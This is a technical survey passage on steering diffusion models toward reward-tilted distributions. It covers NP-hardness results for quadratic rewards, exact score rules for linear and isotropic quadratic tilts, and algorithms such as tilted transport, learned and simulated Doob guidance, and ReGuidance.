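A positive quadratic reward favours outputs far from the centre. For general base distributions, Moitra and colleagues give an efficient sampling algorithm when the reward has low rank, and they prove that this restriction is necessary.

The PARTITION example suggests why. For w = (1, 2, 3), adding 8 · 14 · ‖x‖² to the reward leaves the tilted distribution on the hypercube unchanged, since ‖x‖² = 3 for every pattern. The new reward, 112‖x‖² − 8(w·x)², is never negative, because 14 is the squared length of w, and it has rank 2. In d dimensions, the same step turns the hard negative reward of rank 1 into a positive one of rank d − 1. But the new reward also has exponentially large entries.

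Moitra and colleagues avoid the large entries by starting from a different NP-hard problem, MAX-CUT. Given a graph, it asks whether one can divide the vertices into two groups so that at least k edges join vertices in different groups. The base distribution is now uniform on {0,1}^d, with one coordinate for each vertex, and the value of x_u says which group vertex u belongs to. The reward is

r(x) = (d + 100) × Σ (x_u − x_v)²,

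where the sum runs over all edges (u, v). An edge adds 1 to the sum if it joins different groups and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the edges cut. As a sum of squares, the reward is a positive quadratic, and for a connected graph its rank is d − 1.

In a triangle, no division cuts all three edges, but the six patterns that separate one vertex from the other two cut two edges each. With d = 3, each of these patterns has e²⁰⁶ times the weight of a pattern that puts all three vertices in one group. In general, each additional cut edge multiplies a pattern's weight by e^(d+100). There are only 2^d patterns, so the patterns that cut the most edges together have all but a fraction e^(−100) of the probability.

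To decide whether some division of the graph cuts at least k edges, we run the sampler, round each coordinate to 0 or 1, and count the edges cut. An output has to move by at least 1/2 to round to the wrong pattern, so a Wasserstein-2 error of 1/4 makes at most a quarter of the outputs round wrongly. Each run therefore finds a largest cut with probability about 3/4 or more, and repeating it makes the chance of failure as small as we like. The procedure answers yes only when it finds a cut of at least k edges, so it never answers yes if no such cut exists.

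The entries of this reward matrix are at most about d² for large d. Unlike the rank-1 result, the proof therefore also rules out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the size of the matrix.

Sampling can also be hard with much smaller rewards. Galanis, Štefankovič and Vigoda (2026), in *Critical window for approximate counting in dense Ising models*, locate the boundary almost exactly. Earlier work they cite shows that Glauber dynamics remains fast up to an eigenvalue spread of 1 + α/√d, for any fixed α. They prove that once the spread may reach 1 + d^(−1/2+ε), for any fixed ε > 0, it is NP-hard to approximate the normalising constant Z, even within a factor exponential in a small power of d. Standard methods turn a sampler for these models into an estimate of Z, so sampling them is hard as well. At this boundary, ½ xᵀJx never exceeds about d/2.

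Their proof encodes a hard problem in these weak interactions. It replaces each vertex of a graph with a large cloud of spins that tend to agree. Above the threshold, the spins in a cloud lean together toward +1 or −1, so the cloud behaves like a single large spin. Clouds whose vertices share an edge repel each other, which favours their leaning in opposite directions. Each repulsive interaction between spins is weak, but the clouds contain so many spins that together these interactions favour large cuts, and one can tell from the value of Z whether the graph has a large cut.

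### Worst cases and natural data

All of these theorems imply that a fast algorithm must fail on some problems, but they don't establish how often such problems occur in practice. People routinely reconstruct images with fast approximate methods, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the results seem decent. They describe their hard distribution as not very "nice", since they built it from a one-way function. Natural images presumably have no such cryptographic structure, and deblurring a photograph does not require solving PARTITION exactly.

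The theorems also describe how running time grows with problem size, so they do not give a running time for a particular image model with a fixed number of pixels. They do not rule out methods with a looser goal, such as finding a high-reward output without matching the tilted distribution's probabilities.

The base scores on the hypercube are exact, so better-trained networks would not remove the difficulty. Some real tasks may resemble the hard cases, where many separate modes are plausible under the base distribution and the reward selects a few of them through a combination of coordinates. A design task that requires many interacting constraints to hold at once is closer to this than mild sharpening of a photograph.

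Failures may also be harder to notice in practice than in the proofs. Checking whether an output solves PARTITION takes one addition per number. No comparable check exists for a sampler that returns plausible reconstructions of a scan in the wrong proportions, because each reconstruction may fit the measurement.

If the conjectures hold, these results imply that any method that provably samples the correct posterior in polynomial time must assume something about the measurements or the base distribution. Bruna and Han restrict the measurements, while Gupta and colleagues call for research into properties of the data that would make posterior sampling possible.

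## Algorithms proved to sample linear and low-dimensional convex tilts

The hardness proofs do not rule out efficient sampling for linear rewards, r(x) = ⟨v, x⟩, which are higher for outputs farther along a chosen direction v. For these rewards, Moitra and colleagues show that the exact guidance term takes hardly more computation than the base score, because the score of a linear tilt at one point is a simple function of the base score at another. Their algorithms for more complicated rewards break the tilted distribution into linear tilts and sample those. As before, λ = 1.

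### The shifted-input rule

Write a = √(1−σ²) for the signal level. If someone draws clean outputs from the linear tilt and adds noise, the density at a noisy point x is proportional to

∫ p(x₀) exp(⟨v, x₀⟩ − ‖x − a x₀‖²/(2σ²)) dx₀.

The clean output x₀ appears both in the reward and in the squared distance. Completing the square merges the two. Let x′ = x + σ²v/a. Then

‖x′ − a x₀‖² = ‖x − a x₀‖² + (2σ²/a)⟨v, x⟩ − 2σ²⟨v, x₀⟩ + σ⁴‖v‖²/a².

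Dividing by −2σ² and rearranging gives

⟨v, x₀⟩ − ‖x − a x₀‖²/(2σ²) = −‖x′ − a x₀‖²/(2σ²) + ⟨v, x⟩/a + σ²‖v‖²/(2a²).

Only the first term on the right depends on x₀, and integrating its exponential against p gives the base density at x′, up to a constant. The noised tilt therefore has density proportional to exp(⟨v, x⟩/a) p_σ(x′). Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives its score:

v/√(1−σ²) + s_σ(x + σ²v/√(1−σ²)).

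By Tweedie's formula, this means that the denoiser of the linear tilt at x is the base denoiser at x′. This holds because a noisy point x already acts like a linear reward. The term a⟨x, x₀⟩/σ² in the exponent makes clean outputs x₀ that align with x more probable. Adding the reward ⟨v, x₀⟩ to the exponent is the same as moving x by σ²v/a in that term.

The two-point example confirms the rule. At σ² = 0.5, the base denoiser is tanh(√2 x) and the shift is v/√2, so the tilted denoiser should be tanh(√2 x + v). Multiplying the difference between the two denoisers by a/σ² = √2 gives √2 [tanh(√2 x + v) − tanh(√2 x)], which is the exact guidance term found earlier by direct calculation. At v = 3 and x = −1.5, where DPS barely moved the sample, the shifted point is 0.62 and the denoiser's average rises from −0.97 to 0.71.

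Each sampling step needs one network evaluation, as in base sampling, with no backward pass through the denoiser and no look-ahead samples. Since the rule gives exact scores for the tilted distribution, Moitra and colleagues can pass them to the sampler of Chen and colleagues. If every output of p lies within distance C of the origin, this produces samples whose distribution is within Wasserstein-2 distance ε of the linear tilt, in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and C. The bound does not depend on the length of v, because tilting never creates outputs farther than C from the origin.

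The theorem counts each call to the score oracle as one step, so its running time excludes the work of computing scores, which can be hard. For example, if x is a random vector of d signs, appending all the products x_i x_j makes any quadratic reward in x linear in the longer vector. With exact scores for these longer vectors, the sampler would solve MAX-CUT in polynomial time. So unless BPP contains NP, no polynomial-time algorithm computes those scores accurately at every point and noise level.

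### Adding the same quadratic in every direction

The squared distance in the noise also contains ‖x₀‖², so a similar argument covers the reward

r(x) = ⟨v, x⟩ − (γ/2)‖x‖², with γ ≥ 0.

For γ > 0, this equals −(γ/2)‖x − v/γ‖² up to a constant, so it favours outputs close to the point v/γ. McDonald (2026), in *Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions*, derived the corresponding rule. Given a noisy point x, the clean output x₀ has probability proportional to

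p(x₀) exp((a/σ²)⟨x, x₀⟩ − (a²/(2σ²))‖x₀‖²).

Multiplying by the exponentiated reward adds v to the vector (a/σ²)x and γ to the number a²/σ². Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, use this vector and this number as coordinates, which reduces the rule to two additions. Converting back to an ordinary point and noise level gives

- σ′ = σ/√(1+γσ²)
- x′ = (√(1−σ²) x + σ²v) / √((1+γσ²)(1−σ²+γσ²)).

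The tilted denoiser at x and noise level σ is the base denoiser at x′ and noise level σ′. Tweedie's formula then gives the tilted score. When γ = 0, σ′ equals σ and we recover the linear rule. When γ > 0, σ′ is lower than σ because the reward gives extra information about where the clean output lies.

In the earlier example where one-sample look-ahead guidance overshot the peak, the reward −(x − 3)² on a standard Gaussian base has this form with v = 6 and γ = 2. At σ² = 0.5 and x = 0, the rule gives σ′² = 0.25 and x′ = √3. The base denoiser for a standard Gaussian multiplies its input by the signal level, here √0.75, so it returns 1.5. Calculating the average directly from the exact tilt, which has mean 2 and variance 1/3, gives the same value. One denoiser call per step is therefore enough to reach the correct final mean.

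A negative γ would reward distance from the origin equally in every direction. The rule then fails at high noise, because a²/σ² + γ is negative and no noise level corresponds to a negative value.

### Earlier appearances of the rule

In February 2026, Moitra and colleagues wrote that the linear case seemed to have gone unnoticed, but their May paper acknowledges that it was already implicit in work from 2025. *GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) considers two noisy versions of the same clean output and shows that a single call to the pre-trained denoiser returns the exact average clean output given both. The method takes a weighted average of the two versions, with more weight on the more informative one, and passes it to the denoiser at an adjusted noise level.

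Conditioning on a noisy version of x₀ multiplies the probability of each possible x₀ by the exponential of a linear term minus a quadratic term that is the same in every direction. Conditioning on a second noisy version is therefore a tilt of the kind McDonald treats, and Karczewski and colleagues show that the formula in *GLASS Flows*, by Holderrieth and colleagues, is a special case of theirs. Holderrieth and colleagues wanted the formula for a different purpose, to draw random clean outputs or intermediate points with fast deterministic solvers. They note that TADA, another sampler from 2025, relies on the same mathematical principle. For rewards that favour closeness to a reference point, Karczewski and colleagues credit Liu (2024), whose lecture notes *Let us Flow Together* include a section on training-free Gaussian tilting.

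### Why one direction can be harder than all of them

The rank of a negative quadratic reward is a poor predictor of its difficulty. The rule handles −(γ/2)‖x‖², which has full rank, with one call per step, whereas −(d+5)(w·x)², which varies in only one direction, encodes PARTITION.

The difference arises because the score oracle only covers measurements that are equally precise in every coordinate. Diffusion training adds equal noise in every direction, so the denoiser gives the average clean output conditional on such a measurement. A reward that is equally curved in every direction acts as another measurement of this type, and the two combine into one. A reward in the single direction w makes the measurement more precise in that direction only, so no single noise level describes the combination and the oracle has no matching input.

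On the hypercube, the full-rank reward is constant, so it does not change the distribution. Adding a linear term ⟨v, x⟩ keeps the coordinates independent, but the rank-1 reward makes them dependent. A model trained on noise of every possible shape could handle the rank-1 reward by shifting its input, but computing its denoiser accurately on the hypercube would be as hard as PARTITION.

### Linear rewards in a learned representation

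A reward that is linear in the pixels can measure little more than brightness, colour balance or resemblance to a fixed template. Karczewski and colleagues apply the rule to a representation z = φ(x) in which linear rewards can capture more of an image's content. One example is the image's CLIP embedding, a vector from a network trained to match pictures with captions. A linear function of z can predict properties such as aesthetic quality, and a weighted sum of such functions is also linear.

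The rule needs a diffusion model that generates z. Karczewski and colleagues describe two designs:

- In a joint model, one network denoises the image and its embedding together, with a separate noise level for each. To tilt by a reward ⟨v, z⟩ − (γ/2)‖z‖², the sampler changes only the noisy embedding and its noise level. The network's estimates of both the clean image and the clean embedding are then exactly those of the tilted distribution.
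- In a two-stage model, a diffusion model generates the embedding and a decoder turns it into an image. The reward depends only on the embedding, so the sampler applies the rule to the first stage and leaves the decoder unchanged.

A joint model must be trained on many combinations of the two noise levels, because the rule lowers the embedding's noise level without lowering the image's.

Many embeddings have a fixed length, which makes the quadratic term constant, so every γ gives the same target. Choosing a positive γ keeps the shifted input bounded. Under the purely linear rule, the shift is σ²v/√(1−σ²), which grows without limit as σ approaches 1. With v = 3 and σ² = 0.99, the shift is about 30, while noised data on this scale rarely lie more than a few units from the origin. Exact scores are valid that far out, but a network is not trained on such inputs.

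If the true reward r is not linear in z, the user can fit a linear predictor r̂ and tilt by r̂ instead. Karczewski and colleagues calculate the resulting error when r and r̂ are jointly Gaussian under p. The KL divergence between the two tilted distributions is half the variance of r − r̂, while the divergence between the base distribution and the correct tilt is half the variance of r. A predictor that explains 80 per cent of the variance therefore leaves a fifth of the original divergence. Both divergences grow with the square of λ. For a reward with standard deviation 1 and λ = 5, this predictor reduces the divergence from 12.5 to 2.5, which is still large.

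### Writing a positive quadratic as a mixture of linear tilts

A positive quadratic reward of rank k has the form ½‖Ax‖², where A is a k × d matrix. It favours outputs that are extreme in a few directions. According to Moitra and colleagues, people use such rewards to sample rare events and to encourage novelty in reinforcement learning. With k = 1, the reward pushes outputs toward both ends of a line. A single linear reward cannot do this, but a mixture of linear rewards pointing in opposite directions can.

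The Hubbard–Stratonovich identity, which comes from statistical physics, makes the idea exact. For any vector u with k entries,

exp(½‖u‖²) = (2π)^(−k/2) ∫ exp(−½‖z‖² + ⟨z, u⟩) dz,

where z now stands for an auxiliary vector with k entries. The proof completes the square again. The exponent on the right equals −½‖z − u‖² + ½‖u‖², and the Gaussian in z integrates to one. Setting u = Ax and multiplying by p(x) gives

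p(x) exp(½‖Ax‖²) = (2π)^(−k/2) ∫ exp(−½‖z‖²) p(x) exp(⟨Aᵀz, x⟩) dz.

For each z, the function p(x) exp(⟨Aᵀz, x⟩) is a linear tilt multiplied by its normalising constant Z(z) = E_p[exp(⟨Aᵀz, X⟩)]. A correct sampler can therefore draw z with density proportional to exp(−½‖z‖²) Z(z), then use the shifted-input rule to draw x from the linear tilt with vector Aᵀz. The variable z has k dimensions instead of d, but its density involves the unknown function Z(z).

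### Why alternating between z and x gets stuck

Gibbs sampling appears to avoid this difficulty. It alternates between drawing z given x, from a Gaussian with mean Ax and unit variance in each direction, and drawing x given z, from a linear tilt. Neither step uses Z(z), and in the long run the pair has the correct distribution.

Moitra and colleagues give an example in which the sampler takes a very long time to converge. The base distribution consists of two Gaussian modes centred at u and −u, and the reward is proportional to (u·x)². If the current output is in the mode at u, the next z is almost certainly positive, which tilts the next output toward the mode at u again.

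If the modes are shrunk to the points ±1, the sampler's chance of switching between them can be calculated. Let the reward be ½c²x². Given x = +1, z is Gaussian with mean c and variance 1, and the next output is −1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(2cz)). Averaged over z, the chance of switching is about 0.2 per cent per round at c = 3 and about one in 650 million at c = 6. Both points have the same reward, so the tilted distribution is just the base distribution, yet the sampler still rarely moves between them.

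A sampler that starts from a base sample would get the proportions right in this symmetric case. If one mode lay farther from the origin, the reward would increase that mode's share of the target distribution, but the stuck sampler would keep the base proportions.

### Estimating the normalising constants

The algorithm of Moitra and colleagues estimates Z(z) directly. With v = Aᵀz, the quantity to estimate is E_p[exp(⟨v, X⟩)]. Averaging over base samples fails when rare outputs dominate this expectation, as it did for h. For example, if p returns +1 with probability one in a million and −1 otherwise, and v = 10, then the output +1 supplies nearly all of the expectation, but a thousand base samples would almost certainly miss it.

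Telescoping replaces this one difficult average with many easy ones. Split v into N equal parts, with N at least C‖v‖. The ratio between consecutive normalising constants is

E_p[exp(⟨nv/N, X⟩)] / E_p[exp(⟨(n−1)v/N, X⟩)] = E[exp(⟨v/N, X⟩)],

where the average on the right is over the linear tilt with vector (n−1)v/N. The linear-tilt sampler can draw from that distribution. Since |⟨v/N, X⟩| ≤ 1, every term in the average lies between 1/e and e, so no rare output can dominate it. The constant at n = 0 is 1, and multiplying the N ratios gives the constant at v.

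In the example, ten steps of length 1 are enough. The share of the rare output +1 rises from one in a million to 2 per cent after five steps and 55 per cent after seven, so ordinary sampling can find it by the time it matters for a ratio.

Errors in the ratios accumulate, so each ratio must be accurate to about ε/N for a final relative error of ε. Up to a logarithmic factor, this takes N²/ε² samples per ratio and N³/ε² in total. This total is polynomial in the length of v, whereas direct averaging can need exponentially many samples.

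### The grid and the running time

With Z(z) available at any chosen point, the sampler works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over a ball in the k-dimensional space of z.
2. Estimate Z(z) at every grid point by telescoping.
3. Draw a grid point z with probability proportional to exp(−½‖z‖²) times the estimate of Z(z).
4. Draw x from the linear tilt with vector Aᵀz.

Let D be the largest possible length of Ax. Given x, z is Gaussian around Ax, so it rarely falls outside a ball of radius D + 2√k + 2√(log(1/ε)). Moving z by a small distance t changes Z(z) by a factor of at most e^(Dt), so a grid spacing of about ε/D is small enough. Moitra and colleagues show that this radius and spacing keep the total variation error from the grid within a constant multiple of ε.

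The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, C, the size of A, D^k, k^k and ε^(−k). This time is polynomial for any fixed k but grows quickly with k. At D = 10 and ε = 0.01, the grid has about 33,000 points for k = 1, 920 million for k = 2 and 23 trillion for k = 3. Each point needs its own telescoping estimate. The estimates do not depend on the output, so a user who wants many samples for the same reward computes them only once. Each further sample takes one draw from the table and one run of the linear-tilt sampler.

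Moitra and colleagues took the idea of using the identity from Koehler and colleagues, whose Ising algorithm uses it but requires a formula for the unnormalised density. Moitra and colleagues' algorithm requires only the scores.

The method also combines with McDonald's rule. Suppose a photograph has k missing pixels, and a measurement y records every other pixel with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. Set y to zero at the missing pixels. The reward is then

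−‖x − y‖²/(2s²) + ‖x_missing‖²/(2s²),

where x_missing contains only the missing pixels. McDonald's rule supplies exact scores for the tilt by the first term. The second term is a positive quadratic of rank k, which the grid method can apply to that tilted distribution. Given exact scores, sampling the correct posterior therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed number of missing pixels.

### Convex rewards and the log-sum-exp envelope

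Moitra and colleagues extend the approach from quadratics to any reward r(x) = f(Ax) where f is convex and depends on k directions. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of distance and every possible Ax lies in a ball of radius R. Few convex functions have an exact formula like the Hubbard–Stratonovich identity, so the algorithm builds a rough upper bound on f that corresponds to a mixture of linear tilts, then corrects the difference by rejection sampling.

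A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. Choose points u₁, …, u_m so that every point of the ball is within 1/(2L) of one of them, and let ℓ_i be the tangent plane to f at u_i. At every u in the ball, the highest of these planes is at most f(u) and at least f(u) − 1. The lower bound holds because, between the nearest u_i and u, ℓ_i falls by at most ½ and f rises by at most ½.

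Now define

G(u) = 1 + log(e^(ℓ₁(u)) + … + e^(ℓ_m(u))).

The logarithm of a sum of m exponentials is at least the largest exponent and at most log m more than it. Therefore

f(u) ≤ G(u) ≤ f(u) + 1 + log m.

Each ℓ_i is linear plus a constant, so exp(G(Ax)) is a sum of m exponentials of linear rewards, and the tilt by G is a mixture of m linear tilts. The tilt vectors are Aᵀg_i, where g_i is the slope of ℓ_i, and telescoping gives the weights. The sampler draws one of the m tilts according to its weight, draws x from it, and accepts x with probability exp(f(Ax) − G(Ax)). Otherwise it starts over. Accepted outputs have density proportional to p(x) exp(G(Ax)) exp(f(Ax) − G(Ax)) = p(x) exp(f(Ax)), which is the target.

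For example, let f(u) = |u| on the interval from −1 to 1. The points ±½ are close enough to every point in the interval, and their tangent lines are u and −u. The proposal mixes one tilt in each direction. Here G(u) = 1 + log(e^u + e^(−u)), so the algorithm accepts an output with u = 1 about 32 per cent of the time and one with u = 0 about 18 per cent of the time.

In general, the acceptance probability is at least 1/(e·m), so the sampler needs at most e·m proposals on average. Unlike the base distribution, the proposal follows the reward to within 1 + log m.

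### What the envelope costs

The number of tangent planes m is at most (1+4LR)^k. The running time is polynomial in m, d and the other parameters, so it is exponential in k, but d can be large. The required accuracy does not affect m, because the rejection step removes the envelope's error.

The reward f changes by at most 2LR across the ball, so when LR is small, ordinary rejection sampling from the base distribution is a serious alternative. It accepts a base sample x with probability exp(f(Ax) − f(0) − LR), which is at least e^(−2LR), so it needs at most e^(2LR) draws on average, regardless of k.

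| LR | Tangent planes, k = 2 | Tangent planes, k = 10 | Base draws, any k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 9.8 million | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1,681 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 490 million |
| 100 | 160,801 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

At LR = 1, ordinary rejection is better even with two directions. The envelope is worthwhile for strong rewards in a few directions, where ordinary rejection needs too many base draws but m is still manageable. At LR = 100 and k = 10, neither method is usable, although the envelope's bound is polynomial for fixed k. These figures are upper bounds, so a particular reward may need far fewer planes or draws.

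The envelope also gives a second algorithm for positive quadratics. If Ax ranges over the ball of radius 10 around the origin, the reward ½‖Ax‖² has L = R = 10, so LR = 100. With k = 2, the envelope uses at most 160,801 linear tilts, compared with 920 million grid points in the earlier calculation, but it may need up to 437,000 proposals per output, while the grid method needs one.

### Rewards that need no net of points

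The factor (1+4LR)^k does not arise when the convex reward is itself a log-sum-exp, r(x) = log(w₁e^⟨v₁, x⟩ + … + w_m e^⟨v_m, x⟩) with positive weights. The tilted distribution is then exactly a mixture of m linear tilts, so the sampler never rejects a sample, and the vectors v_i may span any number of dimensions.

The maximum of k linear scores is almost as easy. Suppose a designer has ten linear scores and needs only one of them to be high. The exponential of the largest score is between a tenth of the sum of the ten exponentials and the full sum. Rejection sampling can therefore draw proposals from a mixture of ten linear tilts and accept each with probability at least 1/10. By comparison, the general construction would use up to 9.8 million tangent planes at LR = 1.

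Requiring all the scores to be high at once is a different problem, because the minimum of linear functions is concave. For example, on the hypercube, the maximum of the opposite scores (d+5)(w·x) and −(d+5)(w·x) is (d+5)|w·x|. Rejection sampling with proposals from an equal mixture of the two linear tilts samples from the distribution tilted by this reward, accepting at least half of the proposals. The minimum of the two scores is −(d+5)|w·x|. With integer weights w, every uneven split is again down-weighted by at least a factor of e^(d+5) relative to an even one, so the PARTITION proof applies without further change.

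## Guarantees under extra assumptions or for a different target

The algorithms for linear and low-dimensional convex tilts do not cover one of the most common rewards in practice, the likelihood of a measurement that is more precise in some directions than in others. That reward is a negative quadratic, and the hardness proofs rule out an efficient sampler that works for every such reward and every base distribution. To get guarantees, researchers have therefore placed conditions on the measurement or the reward, settled for a better output instead of a correct sample, or replaced the tilted distribution with another target.

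### Splitting the measurement noise

Suppose the measurement y is the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s added to every pixel. A diffusion model can solve this problem without any steering. If σ satisfies σ²/(1−σ²) = s², the rescaled measurement √(1−σ²) y has the same distribution as the noised data X_σ. Running the ordinary sampler from that point down to σ = 0, with fresh noise at each step, therefore returns a correct sample of the clean image given y.

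Bruna and Han extend this idea to measurements that are more precise in some directions than in others. They derive their method, tilted transport, from a differential equation, but one can also understand it as a way of splitting the measurement noise. Take one direction, measured with noise variance 1/q, so that q is the precision. Multiplying the reading by the signal level a = √(1−σ²) makes the noise variance a²/q. Now treat this noise as arriving in two stages. Diffusion noise of variance σ² first turns the clean output into X_σ, and the instrument then reads X_σ with the remaining variance a²/q − σ². Once X_σ is known, the reading adds no information about the clean output, so the rest of the generation needs no steering. The algorithm has two steps:

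1. Draw X_σ from the noised base distribution p_σ, reweighted by the likelihood of the reading with its smaller noise.
2. Run the unsteered sampler from X_σ down to σ = 0.

If step 1 is exact, the output is an exact posterior sample. The noise level σ² can rise until the reading has no noise left in the most precisely measured direction, which happens at σ² = 1/(1+q_max). For precisions of 4 and 1, this is σ² = 0.2. The first direction of X_σ is then known exactly, and the precision in the second rises from 1 to 1.67. The new problem is easier because the reading is more precise and the base distribution is more blurred.

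### When the new problem is easy

Step 1 still needs a sampler. Bruna and Han use Langevin dynamics, which needs only the score of its target, here the base score plus a linear function of x. Langevin dynamics converges quickly if the target is strongly log-concave, meaning that its log-density curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, which rules out separate modes. They prove that this holds whenever

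(q_max − q_min) χ < 1,

where q_max and q_min are the highest and lowest precisions. To find χ, take all the clean outputs consistent with a noisy point at σ² = 1/(1+q_max) and measure their variance in each direction. The largest value over all directions and all noisy points is χ.

On the hypercube, χ = 1, so the guarantee covers every Ising model with an eigenvalue spread below 1. Bruna and Han had only weaker evidence of hardness for spreads between 1 and 2, but Galanis, Kalavasis and Kandiros later proved NP-hardness for every spread above 1, so a looser condition on the spread alone would not be enough. The guarantee assumes continuous time, and Bruna and Han have not bounded the number of steps for this case.

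For smoother data, the guarantee can hold with very noisy or very precise measurements and fail in between. Let the base distribution consist of points within distance R of the origin, blurred by Gaussian noise of variance δ. Bruna and Han's condition then becomes

R² < (1 + δq_min)(1 + δq_max) / (q_max − q_min).

For R = 3, δ = 1 and q_max = 4q_min, where the noise in the best-measured direction has half the standard deviation of the noise in the worst, the condition holds if the standard deviation in the worst direction is above 4.7 or below 0.43. Their simulations with mixtures of 25 Gaussians in up to 80 dimensions show the same pattern. Tilted transport worked well for very precise or very noisy measurements and less well in between, while Langevin dynamics on the original posterior worked well only for precise measurements.

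Missing pixels are harder to handle because their precision is zero. When q_min = 0, the condition in the example requires the noise standard deviation to exceed 2.8 in the best-measured direction, so it fails for a photograph with some pixels missing and the rest measured accurately. Bruna and Han leave such problems open.

They also show that with imperfect scores, the KL error of the output is at most the error from step 1 plus the squared score error accumulated along the steered path. This bound is useful only if the network is accurate along that path, not just along the paths base samples take.

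Another option is to restrict the base distribution. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) assume that it is locally log-concave and combine diffusion models with annealed Langevin dynamics, which follows a sequence of gradually changing targets. The hypercube-like distributions in the hardness proofs have exponentially many modes and are far from log-concave as a whole.

### Learning the exact guidance term

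Tilted transport works only for quadratic rewards. For a general reward, one can try to learn h_σ(x), the average of exp(λr) over clean outputs given the noisy point x. In *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching*, Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026) leave the base model unchanged and train an additional network to estimate h_σ. They draw clean outputs from the base distribution, add noise, and train the network to predict exp(λr) of the clean output from the noisy one. The best predictor under squared error is exactly h_σ.

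Guidance needs the gradient of log h_σ, however, and a function can be accurate in value but not in slope. The function sin(nx)/n is within 1/n of zero everywhere, yet its slope keeps swinging between −1 and 1 however large n is. Chang and colleagues therefore add a penalty proportional to the squared length of the network's gradient. The penalty biases the estimate, but the bias vanishes as the penalty weight shrinks. With a suitable weight, n training samples and a network of suitable size, Chang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the guidance is at most a constant times

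σ^(−8) n^(−2/(d+8)) log⁴ n.

In 10 dimensions, halving this error takes about 500 times as many samples, and in 100 dimensions about 10¹⁶ times as many. The factor σ^(−8) grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the sampler has to stop slightly early. The squared Wasserstein-2 error of the final distribution is guaranteed to be about ε if the number of samples n is at least of order ε^(−3(d+8)), which is 10⁵⁴ for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. If the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the subspace's dimension replaces d in the rates.

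The theorem assumes that the data are bounded, that the base score is accurate, and that exp(λr) lies between two positive constants. The last assumption is the most important. If B is the ratio of the upper constant to the lower, rejection sampling already produces a correct sample after at most B base draws on average. The theorem is compatible with the hardness results because in the PARTITION construction B is at least e^(d+5) whenever the list has both even and uneven splits. Training a network can still save work when a user wants many samples for the same reward, because each sample then takes a single guided run instead of repeated rejection. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network in the class, so it bounds the number of samples but not the computation needed to fit the network to them.

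### Estimating the term by simulation

*Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents DOIT, a method that estimates the guidance term without training. Its target is the base distribution conditioned on an event, such as the reward exceeding a threshold. The function h(x) is then the probability that the event occurs if the base model continues sampling from x.

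The sampler draws its next point x′ from a Gaussian φ(x′ | x) whose mean depends on x. Differentiating this known density gives

∇h(x) = E[1_E(X) ∇_x log φ(x′ | x)],

where 1_E(X) is 1 if the final output X is in the event and 0 otherwise. The algorithm simulates M complete runs from x, averages this expression over them, and divides by the fraction that succeeded. The estimate points toward first steps that tend to lead to success, and it needs only the reward's values. It therefore also works for yes-or-no rewards, for which differentiating look-ahead samples gives a gradient of zero.

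If no run succeeds, the estimated correction is zero. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that the event has probability at least ρ under the base model, and also that the learned score changes smoothly with x. They prove that the mean squared error of the guidance falls like M^(−1/6), up to logarithms, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. The total variation distance from the desired conditional distribution is then at most of the order of

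TV(data, base model)/ρ + √(guidance error + step-size error).

The part due to simulation falls like M^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many runs at every sampling step.

The assumption about ρ makes rejection sampling practical here too. A user could generate base samples until one lands in the event, which takes at most 1/ρ draws on average and introduces only the first of the two errors. Zhu and colleagues extend DOIT to any target q whose density is at most C times the base density p by defining a random event that occurs with probability q(x)/(C p(x)). This is the acceptance step of rejection sampling, with ρ = 1/C. The theorem therefore shows that the simulated guidance is consistent, but not that it is faster than rejection sampling.

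Most of their experiments use a faster version, which the theorem does not cover. It samples M possible next points and extrapolates each to a clean image using the score already computed at x, so it needs no additional network evaluations. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average aesthetic score rose from 6.37 without steering to 6.73 with this version and 6.71 with full simulation. Each image took 1.3 seconds without steering, 1.7 with the faster version and 39.6 with full simulation. On nine simulated locomotion tasks from a standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, the faster version averaged 87.6 points, compared with 86.1 for the best earlier inference-time method they tested.

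### Improving a reconstruction without sampling the posterior

A different kind of concession is to promise less than a correct sample. Parulekar and colleagues (2025) take this route with a looser notion of approximate posterior sampling, for which they too use annealed Langevin dynamics. Karan, Shah and Chen (2025), in *ReGuidance*, give up the posterior as a target altogether and ask only for an output that is realistic and agrees with the measurement. Their method takes a reconstruction from any existing solver and tries to improve it:

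1. Run the deterministic base sampler backwards from the reconstruction, from clean image to noise, without guidance. This gives the initial noise that the base model would turn into that reconstruction.
2. Run the deterministic version of DPS forwards from this noise, instead of from random noise.

Their first theorem concerns a base distribution with 2^d Gaussian modes, one around each corner of the cube {−R, R}^d, and a measurement that reveals some coordinates of one corner. When the guidance is strong and the run is long, the measured coordinates of the output come close to their measured values, and the others keep the values they had in the initial reconstruction. This happens because the coordinates are independent in this model, so guidance affects only the measured ones, and the forward run undoes the backward run in the others.

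Karan and colleagues also prove that the result fails if the second step adds fresh noise. The sampler then redraws every unmeasured coordinate from the base distribution, regardless of the initial reconstruction. They count this as a failure because the output no longer stays near a mode that the initial reconstruction was already close to. But the coordinates are independent, so a correct posterior sampler would redraw the unmeasured ones in the same way. An algorithm that preserves a good reconstruction can produce the right variety of reconstructions only if the ones it receives already have that variety.

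Karan and colleagues also prove a theorem about realism. The base distribution has two Gaussian modes, and the measurement records one direction at an angle θ to the line through their centres. The initial reconstruction already agrees with the measurement and, among other conditions, lies on the near side of the correct mode. The theorem shows that a slightly simplified version of the algorithm moves the reconstruction closer to that mode's centre. In the plane containing the measured direction and the line through the centres, the distance shrinks by a factor that approaches cos²θ as the guidance becomes stronger, which is one half at 45 degrees. Moving closer to the centre raises the output's probability density, but posterior samples should be spread around the centre, so applying the method to correct samples would make them too concentrated.

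### ReGuidance on images

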